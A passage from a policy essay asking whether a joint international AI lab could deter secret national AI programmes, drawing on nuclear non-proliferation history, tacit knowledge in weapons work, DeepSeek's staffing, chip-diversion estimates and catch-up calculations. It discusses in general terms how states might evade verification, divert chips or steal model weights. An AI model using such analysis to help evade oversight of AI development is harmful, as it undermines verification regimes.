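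During those years, North Korea also sought to enrich uranium, with help from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani A. Q. Khan. In October 2002 American officials said that North Korean officials had admitted this in a meeting, but North Korea denied making the admission. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. It tested its first bomb in 2006.

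The two governments still blame each other. Washington holds that North Korea broke the deal by working on enrichment, because the framework committed the North to an earlier agreement with South Korea that ruled out enrichment plants. North Korea complained that the United States had not kept its own promises. The first reactor was due in about 2003, but construction began in 2002, according to Miller, and the consortium halted work the following year. Washington had also been slow to lift sanctions and normalise relations.

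Both complaints have some merit. North Korea showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant in 2010, which makes its earlier denials hard to believe, although the plant does not show how advanced the work was in 2002. The Americans' delays gave North Korea grounds to doubt that the main reward would ever arrive. Some former American negotiators argue that Washington should have confronted North Korea over enrichment without abandoning a freeze that was working.

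North Korea kept receiving its benefits as long as its enrichment work went unpunished, like the undetected cheat in the defection formula. Inspectors could confirm that the known plutonium plants were idle, but they could not search the whole country for other plants. A joint lab that monitored only its members' declared data centres would have the same weakness.

The delays suggest a different lesson for the governments offering benefits. Miller (2019) recommends that governments make sanctions relief prompt and meaningful, for instance by backing trade with export credits. He also suggests putting nuclear restraint ahead of other disputes, since a state has less reason to limit its weapons if it will remain under sanctions for something else.

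### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil gave up their nuclear rivalry without any large payment. Both had built enrichment plants outside international safeguards, and each worried about what the other was doing. In July 1991 they agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created a joint agency, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. Later that year, the two governments agreed to let the IAEA inspect as well. They joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only later, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

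Each government benefited mainly from knowing that its neighbour was not building a bomb. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma predicts this outcome for states that prefer mutual restraint. This knowledge differs from the usual idea of a membership benefit because a joint lab could not produce it.

The inspections probably resulted from trust as much as they created it. Elected governments had replaced military ones in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. The two countries' presidents had begun visiting each other's nuclear plants several years before the 1991 agreement. Both governments also wanted easier access to foreign technology, so material benefits played some part.

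It is also unclear how much the two countries had to give up. Miller counts both as having pursued weapons, but he notes that scholars dispute whether Argentina ever intended to acquire them. If it did not, inspections only had to confirm that it was not seeking weapons. Inspections would be much harder between the United States and China, which have more military secrets to protect and might each want to win the AI race.

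### What carries over to AI

A joint lab could cut off remote access to its models faster than any nuclear supplier could stop a reactor it had delivered, because the reactor's owner can keep running it on the fuel already loaded and any reserves. If the lab handed over model weights instead, it would have less control than a reactor supplier, because the recipient could run the model without further supplies from the lab.

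Speed would matter little if the country could manage without the models. A member's hospitals, companies and government offices might take years to become as dependent on a joint lab as Taiwan expected to be on American fuel.

Some governments would foresee this dependence and avoid it, as France did when it chose a type of reactor that could produce weapons plutonium without foreign supplies. Competition between suppliers makes dependence easier to avoid. The United States once dominated the nuclear market, but of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide in 2017, only four were exports by American companies. Miller accepts that this weakens American leverage, but thinks trade, finance and military protection could partly make up for the loss.

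The nuclear cases are also a limited guide because threats worked best against American allies that needed imported technology, whereas the United States and China would depend least on a joint lab. South Korea and Taiwan were among those allies, but other countries now depend on them for AI chips.

A breakaway AI programme could also offer a much greater prize than a nuclear weapon. A nuclear weapon may protect a country from invasion, but it has not allowed any of today's nuclear powers to dominate the others. A country that gave up a bomb to protect its electricity supply might still risk losing civilian benefits for a strategic monopoly in AI.

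Inspectors would also find AI materials harder to track. They can measure uranium and plutonium, and a shortfall may reveal a theft. Someone who copies model weights leaves the original file intact, so nothing is missing. Chips are easier to count, but ordinary businesses use them in large numbers. Nuclear inspectors already face a milder version of this difficulty with gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Miller cites research by Scott Kemp, who found that a country with fairly modest technical skills could build centrifuges, and that most countries that developed their own did so undetected.

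Penalties for nuclear programmes also had time to work. Miller argues that even sanctions that fail to end a programme may delay it until a new leader takes power or a security threat fades. Such a delay is useful against a project that takes ten or twenty years, but much less useful against an AI programme if AI systems can speed up the research that produces their successors.

Fuhrmann's finding about training may be the most awkward for a joint lab. The lab could keep its weights and best chips in guarded buildings, but scientists hired from member countries would learn how to build advanced AI, and some would eventually take that knowledge home.

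## Whether gathering the best researchers in one place weakens a defector

A joint lab would teach some people how to build advanced AI, but it could also keep them away from anyone planning a secret programme. Chips and published papers are not enough to produce a frontier model. Engineers have to choose and mix the training data, notice when a run is going wrong, tell a faulty chip from a bad design, and judge from small experiments whether a very expensive one is worth trying. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and pass on by working together, not through documents. If the joint lab employed most of the people with this skill, a defector might have to rely on beginners.

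In the defection formula, a shortage of experts would lower s, the chance that an undiscovered programme succeeds. Halving s was enough to deter cheating when the prize was 100, but with a prize of 1,000 the shortage would have to cut s to less than a tenth of its original value.

Inexperience could also slow a programme and give other states longer to find it. If they have a 10% chance of finding it in any one year, their chance of finding it at some point is 27% if the programme takes three years and 47% if it takes six. With a prize of 100 and the other starting values unchanged, cheating from inside would be worth 11.1 over three years but 5.4 over six, compared with 10 for complying. With a prize of 1,000, cheating would still be worth 53 over six years.

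Nobody has measured how much of the knowledge behind frontier AI is tacit. Weapons programmes provide the best evidence of how far a lack of experience can hold back a well-funded project.

### Copying the atomic bomb

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons depend heavily on skills that nobody has written down. They drew on the history of weapons programmes and on designers' recollections. They concluded that if all design work stopped and the designers died without training successors, the world would in an important sense have "uninvented" the bomb. Anyone who wanted one later would have to repeat much of the original work.

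Their main historical example is the Soviet bomb. Their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* describes how the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave their work top priority, but they still needed four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

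These delays had other causes too. The Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war, so it is hard to say how much of the four years was due to missing skills. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Michael Dennis, 2013) offers a cleaner comparison. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers could read everything written down at the first, Los Alamos. Their first two bombs fizzled, and one failed to knock over the tower it stood on. But the designers had deliberately tried new designs and materials, which partly explains the failures.

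Dennis also cites news reports that in 1982 China gave Pakistan the blueprints for a bomb and enough enriched uranium for two. This seems to have done little to speed up Pakistan's programme, because its engineers still had to learn how to build the device. He estimates that it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and says the United States had only about 50 such people at the height of the Cold War. He concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail at first, but probably does not stop it.

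An experiment at Livermore in the 1960s suggests that some of the knowledge is easier to recover. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts how the laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design, though they did not have to make the plutonium or build the bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi likewise accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly.

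Tacit knowledge can also become less important as a technology matures. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA, which at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Researchers can now buy a machine that does it. In AI, developers already share software that handles many of the difficulties of training. AI systems that could do research themselves would make human experience even less important.

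### Aum Shinrikyo's bacteria

Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, had plenty of money and some trained scientists, but its biological weapons failed completely. A team led by former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig interviewed former leaders of the sect for Yuki, Hough and colleagues' *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). Philipp Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the research, summarises the findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The sect was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and done doctoral work on viruses, but lacked practical experience with bacteria.

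The sect first tried to make botulinum toxin, an extremely strong poison, from bacteria it had collected in soil. It may never have isolated the right species from the thousands in its samples. Danzig's team estimated that it brewed 450 tonnes of liquid in crude homemade tanks. The liquid did not harm the mice members tested it on, and a man who fell into a tank and nearly drowned showed no sign of poisoning. The sect then turned to anthrax, but it seems to have had only a harmless vaccine strain. It sprayed this through a pump that one member said "spouted like a whale", first from a rooftop and later from a truck.

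Its chemists did much better, and their sarin killed 20 people in two attacks. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig explaining that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel".

Aum failed for so many reasons that its case cannot show how much the missing experience mattered. Bleek thinks that even with a deadly strain, the sect would probably have failed to grow it, infected its own members, or sprayed it badly. Senior members exaggerated their progress to please their leader, and fear of a police raid once made them dismantle their laboratories. A secret AI programme might suffer from the same flattery and fear. But Bleek warns against generalising from one very strange case, and a more competent group might avoid many of Aum's mistakes.

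AI development resembles both of Aum's programmes in some ways. Training a model of a kind that others have already described in detail is closer to following a recipe, and running stolen weights takes even less skill. Nobody has a recipe for superintelligence, but an AI team can test a small model within hours and learn from the result. Bomb designers can rarely test a bomb, and Aum could not easily tell whether its bacteria were deadly, so inexperienced AI researchers might learn faster than inexperienced weapons scientists.

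### The survey of Russian scientists

A defector also needs experienced people who are willing to work for it. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Western governments feared that its weapons scientists would sell their skills to hostile states. State funding for Russian science fell by 75% in three years, and thousands of researchers emigrated or changed careers. The United States and its partners responded with grants for civilian research, hoping that scientists who could earn a living at home would stay there.

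In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) tested whether this worked by surveying 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12% had applied unsuccessfully, and 38% had never applied. According to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, an account of a 2004 lecture by Ball, 21% of the scientists were likely to consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their fields, though not necessarily on weapons.

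Western grants appeared to make a large difference. Only 12% of the scientists who had received one were willing to move to those countries, compared with 25% of the others. (Since each group made up half the sample, the overall share would be 18.5%, slightly below the 21% that Ball reported.) Older scientists, women and people who lived in or near Moscow were less willing to go. Those who had done weapons-related research were about as willing as the rest. In an earlier version of the study, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* (2005), Ball and Gerber also reported that grants from Russian sources did not reduce willingness.

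The comparison does not prove that the grants changed anybody's mind. Western funders did not choose scientists at random, and the people who won grants may already have had better prospects at home or closer ties to the West. Russian grants made no difference, which could mean that foreign contacts mattered more than money, or only that Western grants were larger. Ball and Gerber had no access to institutes under the nuclear ministry, where many of the scientists with the most dangerous skills worked. Their study was funded by the State Department's programme for the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), whose grants they were evaluating.

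Saying one would consider a job is also different from taking it. According to Schweitzer's *Swords into Market Shares* (2000), few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets by 2000, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen. Some did try. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a Soviet biological weapons institute, was desperate for work and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in 1992. Dennis believes that Iran later brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers to make fast-acting detonators.

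AI researchers are unlikely to face the poverty that drove Domaradskij to the embassy, at least while companies compete to hire them. A strict international limit could change that by closing the projects they work on. Younger researchers might be the hardest to hold back. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, a later paper based on the same survey, reported that younger Russian scientists were more likely than older ones to hold individualistic views about a scientist's responsibilities.

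### DeepSeek's authors

The Chinese company DeepSeek built its models mostly with people who had little or no experience abroad. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) could trace the careers of 201 of the 223 people who wrote five DeepSeek papers. Of those they traced, 171 were at Chinese institutions and 15 at American ones, according to the Hoover Institution, which published the study.

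Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI Talent Base* notes that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work. Asia Business Daily's *54% of DeepSeek Researchers Educated Only in China* gives the precise share, though it counts 232 authors instead of 223. Johnston and Zegart report that only 24% had any ties to the United States, and that 63% of those had spent just one year there. On these figures, only about 18 of the 201 had spent longer.

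However, the company's 31 most important contributors were experienced researchers, with an average of more than 1,500 citations each. Chinese universities and companies had evidently trained strong researchers without sending them to American laboratories. A joint lab that hired every leading researcher in the United States and Europe would have left most of this team in place.

*DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, the two researchers' 2026 update of their work, identifies 80 contributors with some American affiliation. These contributors averaged 4,108 citations and were the most accomplished group in the data. Most of them are now in China. Among all contributors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up there. Thirteen had spent at least five years in the United States, but most of them returned too, and people who had stayed longer were no more likely to remain.

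These figures could easily mislead a joint lab trying to predict how many of its foreign staff would leave. The data cover only people who contributed to DeepSeek's work, so they omit Chinese researchers who settled in California and never worked with the company. The true share who return to China could be far lower. The data still show that a few dozen people with foreign experience can return and join a much larger group trained at home.

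DeepSeek also benefited from research others had published. If a joint lab hired the researchers who did such work and stopped publishing its methods, a similar company would have less to build on, though it would still have the papers and open models that exist today.

Governments might stop a joint lab from hiring everyone it wanted. Journalists reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Washington's June 2026 order also shut Anthropic's foreign employees out of the company's strongest models. In his plan for Forethought, William MacAskill suggests that other countries might threaten to ban their citizens from working on American AI projects to make Washington share control. A government that stayed outside a joint lab could use the same kind of ban to keep its researchers at home.

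### How many people the lab would have to hire

Nobody knows how many people have enough experience to lead the development of a frontier model. Suppose there are 2,000. The joint lab could employ 90% of them and still leave 200, about as many people as DeepSeek's paper lists as authors.

| Share of experienced people at the lab | Number left outside |
|---|---|
| 90% | 200 |
| 95% | 100 |
| 98% | 40 |
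| 99% | 20 |

The lab would have to employ about 98.5% of the total to leave fewer people outside than the 31 in DeepSeek's key team. No employer is likely to manage that across several rival countries, particularly if some of their governments refuse to take part.

The calculation makes a defector's task look easier than it would be. If the 200 people lived in 20 countries, each country would have an average of only ten. Some would refuse to work on a secret programme, and a defector could not recruit openly, as DeepSeek did. DeepSeek's author list also probably includes many people whose experience was easy to replace, so a programme might need fewer than 200 experts. It might need more if it wanted to go well beyond what others had published.

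Where the lab hires could therefore matter more than what share of the world's researchers it employs. A small country with 15 experienced people might lose all of them to the lab. A sect or a minor company would struggle even more, since it could rarely match the lab's pay or reputation. China would be largely unaffected unless it joined, because so many of its researchers trained and work at home.

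The researchers who stayed outside would disproportionately be people who distrusted the lab, disliked its rules, or were wanted by their governments for other work. Some would be unusually willing to help a defector. They could also train others. DeepSeek was founded only in 2023, so a new organisation can become competitive in much less than the ten years it takes to train a nuclear weapons designer, at least when it can draw on a strong local industry.

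Concentrating researchers might even strengthen the lab's host country. MacAskill names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as possible contractors, so many of the staff would probably work in the United States. If the United States broke away, the kill switches and divided weights could deny it the lab's computers and existing models, but the American staff would still know how to build new models. Foreign employees could refuse to help and leave, but that would be only slightly better for the other members than if they stayed, unless those countries had enough chips for them to use.

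### A. Q. Khan and the founders who left OpenAI

An international project has trained someone who went on to build a weapons programme elsewhere. In 1970, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop gas centrifuges together, which led to the enrichment company Urenco. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working for one of its Dutch subcontractors in 1972. He spoke German, and in 1974 his employer had him translate documents about an advanced German centrifuge. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers, and soon led its enrichment programme. Dennis is somewhat cautious about the accounts of what Khan took because they rest on news reports.

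Khan brought Pakistan both documents and experience. He had seen centrifuges in operation and knew which companies could make the parts. Urenco was a civilian project to supply fuel for power stations, and he could learn what he needed there without a senior position. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but Pakistan had its enrichment plant by the time an appeal court overturned the verdict two years later.

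When Khan later tried to sell the same technology, he offered Libya a complete system for producing nuclear weapons, but Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used it. Libya would have depended on its supplier for the necessary skills. Similarly, a joint lab might lose some documents without much harm, but the danger would be greater if the person who took them also knew how to use them.

The AI industry has seen many more departures, all of them legal. A small group of OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Anthropic has since built some of the world's strongest models, so a few people leaving a leading laboratory can create a serious rival.

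They could do this partly because they worked in the open. The founders raised billions of dollars, recruited more staff and bought access to very large amounts of compute, all of which would be harder to do in secret. Several of those who left OpenAI did so because they disagreed with its leadership or its approach to safety. If a joint lab were the only legal place to build advanced AI, dissatisfied staff could not lawfully continue their work elsewhere. Most would presumably stay or change fields, but a few might see a secret programme as their only way to continue.

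MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about uninventing the bomb suggests that a long ban on frontier training would cause skills to fade as researchers retired or moved to other work. If the MIRI draft stayed in force for decades, a defector might have to relearn much of what today's engineers know. A joint lab would instead maintain and improve those skills. But the MIRI draft would also release many experienced people at the start, when their knowledge was most useful, and existing code, papers and models would make it easier to relearn any skills that were lost.

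### What it would take to keep them

Paying researchers to stay would be relatively cheap. The United States spent more than $1.2 billion between 1991 and 2008, or about $70 million a year, to discourage the spread of weapons expertise from the former Soviet Union, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge*. A joint lab that paid 2,000 people $5 million a year each would spend far more, $10 billion a year, but that is only about 1% of the $1 trillion that MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost by the end of the decade if current trends continue.

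The payments would have to continue for as long as people's knowledge was dangerous, and governments could interrupt them. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* reports that the ISTC in Moscow had given more than $850 million in grants to over 2,700 projects when President Dmitri Medvedev announced in 2010 that Russia would withdraw. A member country could likewise order its citizens home from a joint lab. High salaries would also attract more people into the field, and the lab would not hire all of them.

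Money would do little to stop someone like Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union because he was a communist. The National Academies pointed out in a review of the Russian grants that one or two people like him could do serious damage without emigrating. Vetting can miss such people, as it did when Fuchs passed British security checks. Stricter checks would also turn away more innocent people. If the lab rejected 10% of the 2,000 experts as possible risks, it would create the pool of 200 outsiders it was trying to avoid, some with a new grievance. Rejecting people because of their nationality would do particular harm because so many leading researchers are Chinese.

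The lab could instead restrict what its staff do after they leave. Most of the Russian scientists in Ball and Gerber's survey approved of limits on weapons researchers' right to work abroad, so AI researchers might accept similar rules if they came to see their work as equally dangerous. But many would not, and a lab that controlled where people could live would drive away recruits. International human rights law protects the right to leave any country, including one's own, although it allows restrictions that are necessary for national security. MacAskill worries that the best American researchers might be reluctant to work on a government project. He thinks they would be more willing to join an international one and to put up with "arduous infosec measures", but he offers no evidence for this.

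A travel ban would also leave former staff other ways to pass on knowledge. Parrish and Robinson (2000) observed that concern about Russian expertise had shifted from scientists who emigrated to institutes that trained foreign students. In 1998, for national security reasons, Russia closed a course for Iranians at a technical university in St Petersburg. To prevent this kind of transfer, a joint lab would have to control its former staff's teaching and consulting as well as their travel, perhaps for years. Such broad rules could also silence whistleblowers.

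A shorter restriction might achieve most of the benefit while limiting people's freedom less. The lab could pay departing researchers to stay out of frontier work for two years. If the lab was advancing quickly, much of what they knew would be outdated by the end of that time. This would work less well under a strict limit on AI capabilities, because the methods they remembered would still be close to the best available.

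Dividing knowledge among the staff would make each departure less harmful. Dennis notes that the designers of American bombs, the machinists who shaped their materials and the workers who assembled them each had their own tacit knowledge, and that a working weapon required all of it. A joint lab could likewise separate the staff who prepared its data from those who designed its training methods, so that no one person could take the whole process to a defector. This would not protect the lab if several people left together, as the founders of Anthropic did. It would also slow the work and make mistakes harder to notice. Safety researchers in particular need to know how a model was trained in order to judge why it behaves as it does, so the lab would have to share its most complete secrets with some of the people it most wanted to recruit from outside.

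## How far a small secret programme could get with few chips

A secret programme that found enough experts would still need chips to train models, test which training methods work and run the finished systems. A government can train more engineers within a few years, but it would struggle to make more chips. MIRI points out that the industry depends on TSMC for the most advanced processors and gets most of the fast memory those processors need from three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. China is trying to reproduce every step of this supply chain, but progress is slow. MIRI thinks that if China, the United States and their close allies all belonged to the system, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to produce the latest chips.

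How many chips count as few depends on the limit the programme wants to break. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, about 80 of them could pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, and at 2025 prices they would cost about $2.5 million. A programme with 500,000 H100s would pass it in under an hour and a half and reach MacAskill's threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP in about two months. With today's methods, however, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces a model like DeepSeek-R1, which is far less capable than a superintelligence. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, so researchers usually compare a secret programme's chips with everyone else's.

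### How many chips a state could divert

The most detailed estimates come from a supplement to AI Futures Project's *Plan A*. The supplement considers a Chinese effort to divert chips that begins a year before the agreement takes effect. AI Futures Project is 80% confident that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute this way. The estimate assumes that China runs the effort competently, that the United States enforces Plan A's policies competently, and that the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation, though it might have strong suspicions.

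In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. According to a reader of the supplement, the median is 1.5 million, though a reply noted that this figure does not yet allow for detection. The branch of the scenario in which China attempts a secret programme assumes only about 500,000, or 0.25% of the world's total.

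Scott Alexander's summary, *Introducing Plan A*, is slightly more pessimistic. He reports that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave 3 million unaccounted for. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of Daniel Kokotajlo's interview, about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. These estimates are not independent, because Alexander and Kokotajlo both worked on the scenario.

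Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and investigative reports account for nearly 300,000 of these chips, and Epoch AI thinks the true number is probably higher because much smuggling goes undetected.

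Epoch AI's estimates equal about 0.15% to 0.8% of the 200 million chips in the scenario, which is within the AI Futures Project's range. But smuggling chips past export controls is easier than hiding them from inspectors for years. A Chinese company can now use smuggled chips in an ordinary data centre if its government does not object, but under Plan A, China would have to declare or hide that data centre. On the other hand, American officials have had years to count these chips, and the upper estimate is still more than five times the lower one. An agreement that began with such an uncertain count could not easily rule out a secret stock of several hundred thousand chips.

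The AI Futures Project says its team members had different intuitions about secret programmes and remain very uncertain about them. The range also applies only to a government with a large chip supply and a year's warning.

### How long it would take to catch up

About half of the 200 million chips in the scenario are used for AI research and development. A secret programme with 500,000 chips would therefore have about 1/200 of the compute of the legal projects combined. It could not copy their largest training runs at first, but better algorithms and data would steadily reduce the compute needed to reach the same capability. Once that requirement had fallen by a factor of 200, the secret programme could build a model as capable as the best one available when it started.

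If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, this takes log 200 / log r years. The calculation assumes that the programme learns of every improvement and uses the same share of its chips for training as the legal projects do. The table gives the result for three values of r, and shows how it would change if the programme had more chips or if algorithms improved half as fast.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | 500,000 chips | 1.5 million chips | 500,000 chips, half the rate of improvement |
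|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.8 years | 3.8 years | 9.6 years |
| 6 times | 3.0 years | 2.3 years | 5.9 years |
| 60 times | 1.3 years | 1.0 years | 2.6 years |

The rate of improvement matters more than the number of chips. Tripling the programme's chips saves one year at the slowest rate and about three months at the fastest.

Older estimates, based on how well language models predict text, suggest that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 3 each year. Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), which puts models that took different tests on a common scale, supports a factor of about 6. MIRI's Technical Governance Team argued for a much higher rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025).

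These estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. How well a model predicts text mainly reflects how efficiently it learns from its first, largest body of data. Test scores also reflect better data, later training in reasoning, and imitation of stronger models. Comparing the first model to reach a score with the later model that matched it using the least computing power counts all of these gains together. It can also exaggerate progress, because developers may train small models to do well on particular tests.

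An isolated programme would probably improve more slowly than the highest estimate suggests. It could not imitate the joint lab's strongest models if the lab let nobody use them, and some improvements work only at very large scale. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. MIRI similarly expects that a state with little compute would need many years of research to offset a coalition's advantage. At the 60-fold rate, however, such a state would make up a 200-fold disadvantage in less than a year and a half.

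The table shows how long a secret programme would take to match the level that the legal projects had at the start. By then, the legal projects may be well ahead. Under the MIRI draft they would not be, because its limits apply to everyone who obeys the rules. A successful secret programme would therefore catch up and could then take the lead.

Plan A tries to keep the legal projects ahead by adding chips. It argues that most progress should come from larger training runs, because algorithms leak to secret programmes and chips do not. Each tenfold increase in the legal projects' compute would add 2.1 years to the catch-up time at the slowest rate in the table, but less than seven months at the fastest. Plan A would also require companies to publish their research, which would give a secret programme the methods without having to discover them. It argues that this would discourage companies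 from looking for better algorithms, since they could no longer keep the advantage to themselves. It would also steer research towards methods that are hard to transfer, such as those that work only on a large scale or with particular hardware.

One critic in that discussion doubted that governments could regulate algorithms well. He imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new training method, and American regulators, overwhelmed with complaints about other matters, taking months to notice that it makes models more capable. He thought such rules could at most halve the speed of progress, and he trusted governments more to control physical objects such as chips and chip factories. Halving the speed of progress would still double the catch-up time, as the last column shows. Another participant said a Plan A author had conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic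 progress would have to come from regulation, because publication alone would not be enough.

Some participants expected that researchers working with small models might find a completely new type of algorithm that produced superhuman AI on modest hardware. Chips would then hardly limit a secret programme, and many small groups could start one. Nobody can show that this is impossible, but it would break sharply from the trend so far, in which language models have improved largely through greater scale.

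A secret programme would also lose chips over time. The critic who preferred to control hardware believed that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If a programme lost a fifth of its remaining chips every year and could not replace them, its catch-up time would rise from 4.8 years to about six at the slowest rate and hardly change at the fastest.

### From catching up to superintelligence

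A state that matched an earlier frontier model would still not have superintelligence. Reaching it might take an "intelligence explosion", the rapid progress that many researchers expect once AI systems do AI research. That research would also require compute, to run the systems and test their ideas.

The AI Futures Project estimates that with a tenth of the compute, an intelligence explosion would take about six times as long, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If every further tenfold cut had the same effect, a programme with 1/200 of the compute would take about 62 times as long. An explosion that took the legal projects two months at full speed would then take the secret programme about ten years, or between three and twenty years across the interval. One that took the legal projects a year would take the secret programme several decades.

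This extrapolation is crude but roughly agrees with the project's own result. Alexander reports that a state using the hidden 1.5% would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. He adds that better chips and algorithms would shorten this over time, so the agreement should achieve its aims within a decade or two. He thinks governments could no longer verify an agreement if academic hardware became powerful enough to train dangerous AI.

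In the scenario, the AI Futures Project puts the chance that China's secret programme succeeds at less than 10%. The programme has to make progress fast enough and stay undetected, so the figure depends on both its chips and how well the other side searches. The figure does not measure how likely China is to attempt such a programme.

A secret programme's chance of success also depends on when the agreement begins. In the scenario, it begins about a year before AI can fully automate coding. One of the authors wrote that secret programmes would be much more worrying if the agreement began after that point, because a defector would start with systems that could already do much of the work. The chance of success could therefore be well above 10% if an agreement with the same rules began two years later.

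### Stolen weights

A programme that stole a frontier model's weights would skip the catch-up period and start from a better model than those anyone can download for free.

Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that the reasons to steal American AI were growing. China's reasons had been limited until recently, but leading models were starting to provide a tactical advantage, particularly in cybersecurity. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general use, so a government that wanted to know what Mythos could do would have to steal it. The AI companies also held lists of thousands of newly discovered software flaws, which made them even more attractive to thieves.

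A joint lab that kept its strongest models from members would likewise make the weights more valuable to steal. Letting members use a model under supervision would satisfy some of their curiosity, but it would do little to satisfy a government that wanted to remove the safeguards.

Plan A depends heavily on preventing the theft of model weights. In the scenario, the governments quickly become confident in their security and allow companies to resume building larger models in January 2030. The AI Futures Project says the date is not essential, because the pause could continue if the governments were less confident. It matters more that they can eventually agree on whether theft is possible, and the project lists this as an open question. Alexander describes data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying the weights over them would take decades, and whose guards search everyone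 for storage devices. These measures would not help with weights stolen before the agreement began.

A secret programme that stole a model would still be short of chips. With 500,000, it could run only about one copy for every 200 that the legal projects could run. That might be plenty for a cyberattack, which may need only a few copies, but an intelligence explosion would need many copies working at once and more chips to test their ideas. The stolen model would also fall behind as the legal projects improved theirs, so theft would help a defector most if the limits had stopped those improvements.

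### AI researchers in place of human ones

A defector might make up for a shortage of experienced people by having AI do the research, as companies are starting to do. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to estimate Claude's share. OpenAI wrote the same month in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

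Both companies have commercial reasons to present their systems as capable, and neither figure measures what the systems could do for a beginner. Anthropic's and OpenAI's staff know which problems are worth giving to an AI and can recognise a bad result. A secret programme without such people might get much less from the same model. For now, AI seems to reduce the number of experts a programme needs without removing the need for them.

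If the trend continues, tacit knowledge will protect the rest of the world less than it does today. A rich state with many chips but few human researchers could become a more serious defector. A state with many researchers but few chips would gain less, because running AI systems as extra researchers would take chips away from training and experiments. The AI Futures Project's central estimate is that a tenfold cut in compute would make progress six times slower. If compute were the only thing that mattered, progress would be ten times slower, so the estimate implies that compute is the main constraint once AI does the research.

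Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient for developing frontier models. Anthropic is not a neutral source, since it competes with Chinese companies and makes this claim in an argument for keeping China behind. But the evidence from DeepSeek also supports the claim, since China has trained many strong researchers at home, while Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the country has relied on smuggling for about a third of its compute.

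The main bottleneck seems to be moving from people to chips, though how fast depends on how soon AI can manage research without experienced supervisors. As this happens, hiring the world's best researchers becomes a weaker defence for a joint lab, and controlling the supply of chips matters more. A breakthrough in algorithms, which AI systems might themselves find, could make that control less effective too.

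### Whether a poor chance could still be worth taking

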